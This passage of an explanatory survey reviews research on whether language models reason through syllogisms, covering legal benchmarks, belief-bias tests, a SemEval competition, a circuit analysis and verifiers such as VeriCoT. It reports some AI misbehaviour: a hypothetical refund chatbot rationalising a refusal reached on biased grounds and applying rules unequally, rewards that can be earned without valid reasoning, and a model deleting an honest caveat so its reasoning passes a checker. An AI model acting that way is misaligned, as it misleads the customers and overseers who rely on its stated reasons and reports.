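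All four models that Deng and colleagues tested named the charge more accurately with the syllogism than without it, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. ChatGPT's first answer named the correct charge 55.0% of the time, up from 44.3%. Its sentencing score rose much more, from 28.0% to 53.2%. For two of the other models, much of the improvement in sentencing came from answering more often, because without the syllogism they often replied that they lacked enough information.

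Removing the retrieved law reduced ChatGPT's accuracy on charges to 39.9%, lower than with no syllogism. In SR-FoT, the general-purpose method described earlier, removing the major premise made hardly any difference. This is probably because the SR-FoT model usually had to write the rule itself, whereas here a library supplied the text of the law, which could provide information the model lacked. The comparison isn't exact, because removing the law also removed the step that explains how it applies.

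The scores for the minor premise are less trustworthy because ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the reference versions, which workers with legal training then corrected. ChatGPT's descriptions of the objective elements scored 96% for overlap with the reference versions, while the next best model's scored 66%. ChatGPT's score is high partly because the correctors left most of its wording alone.

### Training a model to write syllogisms

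SyLeR trains the model to produce the format, rather than only prompting for it, and retrieves statutes and precedents for the major premise. In a typical question, an employee of three years asks whether they can sue their company over unpaid social insurance. In the answer, the major premise quotes the relevant article of China's Social Insurance Law, the minor premise restates the employee's situation, and the conclusion advises them what to do.

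The model first learns from sample syllogisms. GPT-4o wrote these with the reference answer in view, so each one is an argument for a conclusion it already had. The trained model won't necessarily work backwards too, since it has no reference answer when a user asks a question. But it can only learn from the samples what a good justification looks like, because they don't show anyone using the premises to find the answer.

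Training then continues with a reward, a score that the model learns to increase. The reward has a term for each part of the syllogism, and each term measures similarity to a source:

- for the major premise, the retrieved law
- for the minor premise, the user's question
- for the conclusion, the reference answer

No term in the reward compares one part of the response with another. A model could quote the right statute, summarise the facts well and give the expected answer, and earn a high reward even if the answer didn't follow from the statute and the facts. The reward also doesn't measure whether the model would answer differently under a different statute. It bears on two of the checker's four questions, whether the rule is right and whether the facts are right, but not on whether the conclusion follows from them or whether the model used them to reach it.

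Human raters gave SyLeR 4.66 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the alternative. These ratings measure how plausible the reasoning looks, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. SyLeR's answers may also be better in substance, though, because they draw on retrieved law.

### Invented and altered laws

A model trained on many copies of a famous statute may have learned how cases under it usually end. Researchers can rule this out by inventing a statute. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, did so after finding that text-davinci-003, the newer of Jiang and Yang's two models, recalled real statutes poorly. They asked it to recite 530 sections of the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Only eight of its attempts resembled the requested section more than the other sections in the same part of the code.

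The invented statutes define nonsense words in terms of other nonsense words. In one, an "infarber" is any "purentiable" or any "digirderasters", and later subsections define those two terms. The model was told that Emma was an "artion" and asked whether the subsection on purentiables applied to her. It correctly wrote that an artion is a type of digirderasters but wrongly concluded that the subsection on purentiables applied, so a checker could have approved every premise and still received a wrong answer.

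On statutes this simple, the model was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In nearly all its errors, as in the one about Emma, it used a provision that didn't apply. After two worked examples it got all 1,000 questions right, so the reasoning was within its ability. On the most complex statutes, which had three levels of definitions with three alternatives each, it reached only 81% even with the examples. A current model would probably do much better, but the method is still useful because the model can't have memorised the answer.

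Changing a real case is harder than inventing a statute. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test that moves the dates in a judgment past a legal deadline to see whether a system's verdict changes exactly when the statute requires. In an early version, the researchers changed only the main date. The judgments still contained phrases such as "the day before", so they contradicted themselves, and the systems' mistakes were partly due to these faulty texts. The final version rewrites every related date and then searches for any it missed. Someone testing the refund chatbot by changing day 34 to day 28 would likewise have to remove the customer's remark about having had the kettle for nearly five weeks.

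In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts the same and changed the law the model had to consider. In one comparison, seven open-weight models judged whether the same facts were a violation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The models almost always named the article they were asked about, partly because the prompt told them to name their authority. Their verdicts changed with the article in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested that way.

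The same facts can violate both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. The results on confidentiality agreements are easier to interpret because Sadhu and colleagues picked out 12 cases in which the correct answer was yes for one contractual obligation and no for another. A model that got both right would change its answer every time, but the six models tested did so in only 50% to 67% of cases. Each model therefore got one of the two answers wrong in at least a third of the cases, even though it usually named the right obligation.

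Twelve cases are too few to give a precise rate. Changing the obligation also changes the question, so the test doesn't isolate whether a model uses its stated rule. A model could also give the same answer twice because it misread the contract. Still, the results show that naming the right authority is weak evidence that a model has applied it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models rarely changed their answers. That is less worrying, because the rest of the excerpt still described the legal point, and a new case name wouldn't change a good lawyer's mind.

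### Separate scores in 2026

The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that most legal benchmarks still check only the final answer. Some newer ones are stricter. In *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a model must classify a business, decide what the business did wrong, find the legal basis and set the penalty under Chinese environmental law. The answer passes only if the penalty and the key earlier steps are all correct. Under this standard, the robbery verdict with the wrong article number might well fail.

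*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave separate marks for the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes in models' answers to 750 Chinese legal problems. Legal experts wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Gemini 3.0 Pro applied it. The table shows the percentage of available marks that four of the 24 models earned.

| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
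| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.0 | 77.8 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 45.1 |

All 24 models scored highest on facts and lowest on statutes. This is roughly as expected, since the problem states the facts but the model must supply the law. A model loses marks on statutes for leaving out an article the experts wanted, so a low mark doesn't always mean it cited a false rule.

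One of the problems concerned a couple who divorced, went on living together and later disagreed about lottery winnings. The model's answer got 10 out of 10 for its conclusion but 5 out of 20 for statutes, because it cited one relevant article on joint ownership and missed another on how to divide the property. An AI judge gave the answer 76.5 out of 80 without the experts' marking scheme and 49 with it. The example suggests that separate parts are most useful to a judge who knows what each part should contain.

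Shi and colleagues gave the reasoning more weight than the other parts because a legal rule rarely fits the facts without some argument. But they had the models state the conclusion first, to suit readers who aren't lawyers, so these scores measure only the quality of the justification.

Legal reasoning can also look complete and still be wrong. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to decide freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court decides these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary. GPT-5.4 included nearly all the steps even when the prompt didn't list them.

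In one case about a Turkish prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". If the interference was unlawful, there was a violation, which was enough to decide the case. GPT-5.4 still completed all four steps, working through the remaining ones as though it hadn't reached that finding.

Three law students rated how thoroughly the model carried out each step. With step-by-step instructions from a legal expert, the average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but accuracy didn't improve. Across the answers, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct verdict was just 0.08. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning quality. But there were only 22 cases, and GPT-5.4 got four or five wrong with each prompt, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Always answering "violation"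 would also have been right 77% of the time, so a correct verdict was weak evidence of good reasoning.

### Do judges reason this way?

Legal scholars were arguing about whether syllogisms explain decisions long before language models existed. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases" and that the decision would depend on a judgment or intuition "more subtle than any articulate major premise". For example, one can believe both that people should be free to make contracts and that a state may protect workers' health, but neither principle determines how many hours a baker may work.

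The difficulty also arises with everyday rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses an apartment owner's rule against wearing shoes, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule but doesn't dirty the floor, while a guest with filthy bare feet obeys it but does. A syllogism can support either verdict on each guest, depending on whether its major premise follows the rule's wording or its purpose. Jiang and Yang make a similar point about courts. In their view, the step from premises to conclusion matters less than how a judge reaches the premises by interpreting the law and reconstructing the facts.

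The American legal realists, who were most active in the 1920s and 1930s, took Holmes's doubts further. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, wrote in 1929 that a judge decides by a hunch and then looks for reasons to support it. If he was right, many published judgments are rationalisations in the sense used here, even when every sentence in them is true. A judge who does this is like the chatbot that refused a refund because of the words "complains a lot" and then cited the 30-day rule.

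One reply is that a justification can be tested whatever its origin. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in 1961 that how a judge reaches a decision is separate from how the judge justifies it. An appeal court can check whether the statute is in force, whether the evidence supports the facts and whether the ruling follows, without knowing what first inclined the judge towards a verdict. If the judgment passes these checks, the losing side has received a proper legal reason, even if the judge started with a hunch.

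The reply also works for language models, up to a point. Raina and colleagues graded only GPT-5.4's published assessment and compared its hidden reasoning to a court's private deliberations. But a court's published reasons also constrain its later decisions, because lawyers can quote them in the next case and ask for the same treatment. A rule that a chatbot states to one customer doesn't constrain its reply to the next customer in this way.

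A reviewer who checks each justification separately can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose the chatbot waives the 30-day limit for most customers and enforces it only against those whose file says "complains a lot". Every refusal would cite a real rule and correct dates, and would be upheld on appeal. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to look at the customers who returned their goods just as late and got refunds.

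## Given the premises, do models draw the conclusion that follows?

An answer in syllogism form can go wrong in its rule, its facts or the step from both to the conclusion. To test that step alone, researchers write the premises themselves and ask a model whether a given conclusion follows from them. The premises may be false, but the model has to treat them as true.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example with an absurd conclusion:

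> All mammals walk.
> Whales are mammals.
> Therefore whales walk.

This argument is valid, because whales would have to walk if both premises were true. Another of their examples has a believable conclusion:

> All flowers need water.
> Roses need water.
> Therefore roses are flowers.

Every line is true, but the argument is invalid. By the same reasoning, mice would be insects because all insects need oxygen and so do mice. The argument would be valid if the rule were that everything that needs water is a flower.

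Someone who judges these arguments by whether their conclusions are believable gets both wrong. This is belief bias, which language model researchers also call the content effect. People can make the same mistake with the refund argument without its "only", since most people expect a shop to refuse a late return. To separate logic from belief, a test needs valid and invalid arguments, with believable and unbelievable conclusions for each. Some tests also use statements with invented words, such as "all blargs are zimons", which nobody has beliefs about.

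### Early results

People find some syllogisms far harder than others. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a review of six studies in which people were right 90% of the time on one form and 1% of the time on another.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that early language models, like people, tended to call a conclusion valid if it agreed with common beliefs and invalid if it didn't. They detected no effect of content on simpler inferences, where both models and people scored high. Eisape and colleagues then compared people with Google's PaLM 2 models. Even the largest of these models had systematic biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the terms, as Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) note in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*.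 Bertolazzi and colleagues found that open models were reluctant to answer that nothing follows, even when that was the correct answer.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that other researchers have found the bias in several rules of propositional logic, the logic of words such as "if" and "or", as well as in Aristotle's forms. Many rules that shops and courts apply contain an "if".

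### Near-perfect scores

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions. One version used ordinary words, one used invented words, and the other two reversed the order of the premises. The table gives results for nine of the models, in percent. The last two columns show accuracy when logic and belief agree and when they conflict.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
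|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 99.6 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 46.7 | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93.1 | 61.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 16.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 |

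Six of the 14 models scored above 95%, and the best made fewer than five mistakes per thousand answers. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-OSS-20B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 30 points. Showing the models four worked examples lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%. Telling them to think step by step made no significant difference, but the same prompt required a one-word reply, which left little room for written steps.

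Twelve of the models did better when logic and belief agreed, by up to 47 points. Much of this gap can be explained by a tendency to answer "incorrect", though Poddar and colleagues interpret it as belief bias. They counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, so most of the arguments in the "agree" group are invalid (64 of 82) and most of those in the "conflict" group are valid (58 of 78). A program that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap that would look like belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B, which has the largest gap, came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of valid arguments.

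Some of the bias is probably real, because Kimi-K2's slight tendency to reject valid arguments accounts for only about 1.5 points of its 7.5-point gap. So a model that is right 96% of the time can still make most of its mistakes where belief and logic conflict.

### Does "all" imply "some"?

A sign that reads "All trespassers will be prosecuted" can be true even if nobody ever trespasses. In modern logic, every "all" statement works this way. In Aristotle's logic, "all S are P" implies that there are some S, so "all unicorns are mammals" implies that some unicorns are mammals. Of the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic, nine depend on this assumption and are invalid in modern logic.

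Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese to test whether models follow traditional or modern logic. GPT-5 followed modern logic throughout, accepting every argument in the 15 forms that are valid under both and rejecting every argument in the nine that are valid only under traditional logic. OpenAI's earlier o3 was at least 99.5% consistent with modern logic, while GPT-4o mostly followed traditional logic.

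Other strong models switched between the two. In English, Gemini 3 Pro accepted about 3% of the arguments in the nine disputed forms when their subject was something that exists, and about 96% when it was something that doesn't, such as a unicorn. It should have done the opposite, because the inference can lead from true premises to a false conclusion only if the things don't exist. Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern more weakly, accepting about 20% and 58%.

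GPT-5's perfect score shows less than it might seem to, because every argument in the test is valid by the traditional standard. A model can earn full marks on that standard by accepting everything, as the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did in English. The test includes no arguments that are invalid by both standards, like the one about roses.

When someone applies a rule to a particular case, such as an item on a shop's counter, it seldom matters whether the rule implies that such things exist, because the item plainly does. It can matter when someone reasons from one general rule to another. For example, a policy that all returned gift cards are credited within a week doesn't imply that anyone has returned one.

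### The SemEval competition

SemEval-2026 Task 11 was a competition in which research teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of their content. The main task had 960 English syllogisms for training and 191 for testing. Other versions added irrelevant premises or used eleven more languages. The arguments are less tidy than textbook ones. In one, the conclusion that "every canine falls under the category of mammals" is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals.

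At least one team got everything right on the main task. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model and some fixed text patterns identify the form of each argument, and a program checks whether that form is in a list of the 24 valid ones. The language model therefore never has to judge whether a conclusion follows. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model judge validity itself, after training it on arguments with placeholders instead of real-world terms. It reached 96.3%.

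*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, that was much better at translating arguments into logical formulas than at drawing inferences from them. When asked directly whether arguments were valid, the model was right 84% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96% when the model only translated the arguments and a theorem prover judged whether they were valid. When the model judged the same formulas itself, accuracy was 79%.

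Larger models need less help, and translating arguments for a solver can then reduce accuracy. Akinfaderin and Diallo took a majority vote over five combinations of model and prompt, using three open models, and got 93.4% of the training syllogisms right. When a model translated the arguments and a solver judged them all, accuracy was only 74.7%. The solver's logic was correct, but the translations were often wrong. Mistranslating a valid argument usually makes it invalid, so this version accepted only about half of the valid arguments. One premise that caused trouble was "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass but looks like a statement about what humans are not. Double negatives like this are common in laws and contracts.

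The majority vote, by contrast, was more likely to accept an invalid argument than to reject a valid one. It wrongly rejected about 4% of valid arguments, whether or not their conclusions were believable. It wrongly accepted about 10% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 8% of those with unbelievable ones, so believability made little difference. Using the solver only to settle three-to-two votes raised accuracy to 94.3%. The solver reversed the majority in 30 of those votes and was right in 19.

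### How many of the errors are real?

Some of the apparent mistakes come from the answer key. Kartáč and colleagues checked all 21 errors their system made on 500 of the training syllogisms. The key was wrong in ten, nine depended on differences between logical conventions, and only two were clear mistakes by the system. For example, one argument went from "all animals are flightless" and "all birds are animals" to the conclusion that no birds can fly. It is valid, but the key marked it invalid, which is the mistake that belief bias would produce. The organisers seem to have corrected such labels in the test set, where four of the system's ten errors were clear mistakes.

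The competition's measure of the content effect has a similar weakness to Poddar and colleagues'. It averages two kinds of difference in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments. The second kind may have nothing to do with content, so a system that rejects too many arguments, plausible and implausible alike, gets a high content effect. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver scored 26 on this measure, compared with 3.4 for the vote, even though a solver doesn't use the meanings of the words.

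Teams were ranked by a score that divides accuracy by a penalty for the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The penalty rises steeply at first, so a system that got one of the 191 test arguments wrong would drop from 100 to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that a system with 98% accuracy and no bias would, on average, have a measured content effect of about 2.3 through chance alone, enough to reduce its score to less than half of a perfect one. In their simulations, only four of the submissions had a content effect that chance couldn't easily explain. The ranking therefore shows which systems made almost no mistakes but is a poor guide to which ones had a belief bias.

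Results for the same model can also differ widely between tests. GPT-OSS-20B was 99.5% accurate in Poddar and colleagues' test, but Akinfaderin and Diallo left it out of their vote because its combined score in preliminary tests was no higher than 21, compared with 39 for the vote. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking rejected 57% of the valid arguments in Poddar and colleagues' test but accepted nearly all of Zang and colleagues' arguments in the 15 undisputed forms. Gaps this large probably reflect the test more than the model's logic. For instance, Akinfaderin and Diallo's program counted any reply it couldn't parse as "invalid", which would penalise a model that ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

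### Weaker models and simpler steps

Very small models still do badly. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained two small Flan-T5 models to label conclusions as true, false or unknown given the premises. The larger model did best in ordinary English, with an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The smaller one scored 0.13 in English and 0.35 in a notation made mostly of plus and minus signs. The comparison used only 61 test problems, so small differences mean little. Most of the problems had more than two premises or included words such as "or", which made them harder than a standard syllogism, so these results don't conflict with the near-perfect scores of stronger models on simpler arguments.

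Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for immediate inference, which means drawing a conclusion from a single premise. They report that even the best models they tested have systematic weaknesses in it. For example, "no cats are dogs" implies that no dogs are cats, but "all flowers need water" doesn't imply that everything that needs water is a flower. Reversing an "all" statement this way would also make the argument about roses seem valid.

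### Working out the form first

If content distracts a model, one remedy is to have it deal with the form before the content. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Thinking in Schemas* with a two-stage method called Boethius. The model first analyses the premises to find their logical form. It then applies that form to the actual argument and judges whether the conclusion follows, without considering whether the conclusion is plausible.

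For the argument about roses, the first stage would give something like "all F are W, all R are W". Nothing in this form connects R with F, so "all R are F" doesn't follow, and the model can determine this before considering roses and flowers. For the argument about whales, the form would be "all M are W, all H are M", from which "all H are W" follows.

Ranaldi and colleagues report that Boethius was consistently more accurate than existing methods and substantially reduced the content effect. This held both for large models given only instructions and examples and for smaller models trained on this kind of reasoning. Unlike Fu and colleagues' system, Boethius doesn't use a lookup table for the final judgement.

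A checker can also inspect the written form. If a model turned "items returned within 30 days are refunded" into "only items returned within 30 days are refunded", the checker could see the extra "only". But the first stage has to get the form right, and the SemEval systems' trouble with double negatives suggests that mistakes will be concentrated there.

### Inside a network that completes a syllogism

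Accuracy scores don't show how a model gets from the premises to the conclusion. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced this process in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it text such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "mortal", which completes the syllogism, and "humans", the middle term, which would only repeat the first premise.

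To find a mechanism that didn't depend on knowledge of the world, they first used letters, as in "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C." They used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another run to see what that part causes. In a second run, they changed the second B to an unrelated letter, which broke the link between the premises. They then put pieces of the intact run's internal state into the broken run, one at a time, and looked for those that restored the model's preference for C.

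The pieces that mattered most were certain attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They work in roughly this order:

1. Some early heads favour B, because B followed "all A are" in the first premise.
2. Other heads register that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head uses this information to lower the score for B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the more likely next word.

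The network thus initially favours the wrong answer, then reverses this by suppressing the repeated middle term. Kim and colleagues point out that a trained logician would apply a rule of inference differently. Performance fell when they disabled these heads, and returned to its original level when they disabled all the other heads instead.

With real words, the same heads were still necessary. They were nearly enough by themselves when the premises were true, as with the mortal men, but not when the premises were false, as in "all pilots are people, all people are blond", so the network must have been using other heads as well.

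A further test changed only the subject, the equivalent of "men", which has no bearing on whether "mortal" or "humans" is the right completion. Changing it made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words it reduced the network's preference for the right answer, by an amount that varied greatly between examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that additional heads carrying knowledge of the world contaminate the inference. The evidence for these heads is less direct than for the main circuit, because the tests show that the words matter but not what each extra head contributes.

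GPT-2 Medium was also not very good at the task. On the form used in the mortality example, it preferred the right word 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored below 60% on 11 of the 15 valid forms, and 4% on the worst. Newer small models did better but still had trouble with false premises. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 100% of the arguments written with letters, 99% of those with true premises and 90% of those with false ones. Llama 3.2 1B scored 100%, 81% and 70% on the same three sets. Both suppress the middle term in a similar way, though Qwen does so at a different position in the text.

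The study used only valid arguments, so it can't show what the circuit does when no conclusion follows from the premises. A mechanism that avoids the repeated word would still favour another word, and the result might look like a conclusion. It is unknown whether the largest current models work like this. Kim and colleagues found that the heads' contributions became more complex as models grew, and current models can reason in writing before they answer.

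### How much checking the last step needs

When a strong current model reasons from two plainly worded premises, the inference is the part of the syllogism that least needs checking. In Poddar and colleagues' test, the three best models got the inference wrong less than 2% of the time, even when logic and belief conflicted. A checker with limited time would do better to look up the rule and confirm the facts. In *PLawBench*, for example, all the models did worst at citing the right statutes.

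The last step is still worth checking if the model is small, the premises contain double negatives, or the argument has more than two premises. It is also worth checking if the conclusion is what everyone expected, because a model and a human checker can then make the same mistake. The low error rates come from tests in which someone asked the model whether a conclusion followed. A chatbot replying to a customer isn't asked that question, and may leave out the word "only" where its argument needs it.

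A simple precaution is to replace the important terms in the rule, facts and conclusion with invented words, then ask a model in a fresh conversation whether the conclusion follows. For example: "Blargs that arrive within 30 days are glorped. This blarg arrived on day 34. So it is not glorped." The rule doesn't cover blargs that arrive after 30 days, and this gap is easier to notice without expectations about shops. The best models do well with invented words, so they should usually catch it.

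Good results on these tests don't show that a model uses premises it wrote itself. In the tests, the researchers supply the premises, and when the words are invented, the model has no other information to use. A model that writes its own syllogism can also draw on the rest of the prompt. The chatbot that refused a refund because of the note "complains a lot" could get full marks on every benchmark described here. Skill at inference may even make such a rationalisation harder to spot, because it lets a model choose premises that validly support an answer it reached on other grounds.

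## Do separate premises help programs and people find errors?

Anyone who checks a long solution has to work out which earlier lines each new line depends on. A syllogism saves this work, because its conclusion should depend only on its two premises. If that makes mistakes easier to find, a program that checks each step against its own premises should catch more of them than a program that reads the whole solution at once.

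### Linking each step to the steps it needs

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems. A language model goes through a written solution and lists each step's premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify that step. These premises can be subtotals or other intermediate results, so they don't divide into a general rule and the facts of a case.

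The method then makes three checks:

1. Does the step, read by itself, contain a mathematical mistake?
2. Is it consistent with its premises?
3. If it passes both checks, is one of its premises wrong?

A model makes the first two checks, and the third only requires following the links. A step that fails the third check is an "accumulation error", meaning a correct step built on a wrong one. Suppose a shop gives refunds for 60 days, but its chatbot states the limit as 30 days and refuses to refund a kettle returned on day 34. The refusal follows from the premises, so a checker who marked it as bad reasoning would miss the actual error, which is the stated limit.

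To test the method, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solve problems from four datasets. For each dataset, they sampled 50 solutions with right answers and 50 with wrong answers, and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions to make more wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the answer key. Two of the researchers inspected 71 items and found problems with the key's premises in four and with its error labels in five.

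Three of the larger models found between 89% and 98% of the premises in the key, though they also listed steps that weren't needed. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a correct step look unsupported. The table shows, in percentages, how accurately four models labelled steps as correct, wrong or accumulation errors, first with the whole solution in view and then with the premises they had identified.

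| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 64.5 | 60.2 → 54.9 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 → 81.9 | 69.8 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 → 80.6 | 67.5 → 77.3 | 62.5 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 76.5 | 68.6 → 73.0 | 69.4 → 79.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 6 to 16 points, but the full results range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17. The results also give correct solutions less weight than wrong ones, which favours a method that flags errors more often. If correct solutions, wrong solutions and solutions with inserted mistakes counted equally, GPT-4o's gains would fall from 4–11 points to 2–8.

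False alarms were a serious problem for the smallest model. On correct solutions to MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 51% when it used premises. GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 92%.

Much of the improvement came from identifying errors that follow from an earlier mistake. In wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o correctly labelled 13% of these accumulation errors when it saw the whole solution and 45% when it used premises. For original mistakes, the figure rose from 48% to 55%. A checker who only wants to know where a solution first goes wrong therefore gains less than the averages suggest. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the premise method asks about each type of mistake separately, while the other method asks for a label in a single prompt.

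This method would probably help little with a three-line syllogism, which has few irrelevant steps. It could help more with a long answer made of many syllogisms, because one false premise near the beginning can affect everything after it.

### Supplying a missing premise

Links between steps can't help if the premise an argument needs isn't in the text. The refund argument without its "only" is like this. VeriCoT, a system that Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) describe in *VERICOT*, tries to find such premises and write them down. It handles each step of a chain of thought as follows:

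1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A solver determines whether the statements accepted so far imply the formula or contradict it. If they imply it, VeriCoT accepts the step. If they contradict it, VeriCoT records an error.
3. If they do neither, a model proposes premises that would support the step, taking them from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these too and discards any that contradict what it has already accepted.
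4. The solver tries again with the new premises. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT calls it "ungrounded".
5. As an optional extra, another model judges the premises. It compares those from a document with the document, and decides whether those from common sense are acceptable.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the model must decide whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain of thought includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", which doesn't follow from his birth year alone. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. It then finds the rule in the source document that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and the solver confirms that Charlie qualifies.

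The paper is wrong that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15", because someone who is at most 18 can also be at most 15. The solver would instead find that the step didn't yet follow, and VeriCoT would look for a premise to support it. Whether it caught the mistake would then depend on which premises the model proposed and whether the judge accepted them.

The same could happen with the refund. Given the rule "items returned within 30 days are refunded" and a return on day 34, the model might add "late returns are not refunded" as common sense, and the refusal would pass the check. VeriCoT lists the premises it adds, so a person could compare this one with the shop's terms. But someone who saw only that the argument had passed wouldn't know to look at that premise.

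### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test VeriCoT on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small puzzles made of invented facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and SARA has questions about US tax law. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
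|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

On the puzzles, a pass was good evidence that the answer was right. On the other two sets, answers were right nearly as often when the reasoning failed the check. Only about 86 biomedical chains and 56 tax chains passed, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Feng and colleagues call the middle column of results "precision", but it measures whether the final answer was right. A chain can pass and reach the right answer through a false premise.

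Pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% when premise generation was switched off. This suggests that almost every chain relied on unstated premises, even in puzzles that supply all the facts and rules. A checker that required every premise to be stated would therefore reject nearly every argument.

A judge model accepted most of the added premises. For the tax questions, it found support in the text for 94% of the premises from documents and judged 84% of the commonsense premises acceptable. A reader can't look up the commonsense premises in the source.

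Most failures were ungrounded steps. In one puzzle, the model wrote that the mouse ate the tiger and that nothing else ate anything. The second claim was unsupported, but the answer didn't depend on it and was right.

An added premise can also expose a mistake. In one biomedical question, according to the source, certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The chain of thought included the conclusion that large drug molecules could pass through too. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction.

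The tax example is more worrying. The model had noted that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because the extract from the statute gave no information about geographical limits. VeriCoT couldn't translate a possibility into its logic, so the chain failed. Given this feedback, the model deleted the caveat and the chain passed. The argument became easier to verify, but it was still unknown whether the law had a geographical limit.

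Letting the model revise its failed chains raised the pass rates by 8 to 15 points, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points on each set and fell slightly on the puzzles.

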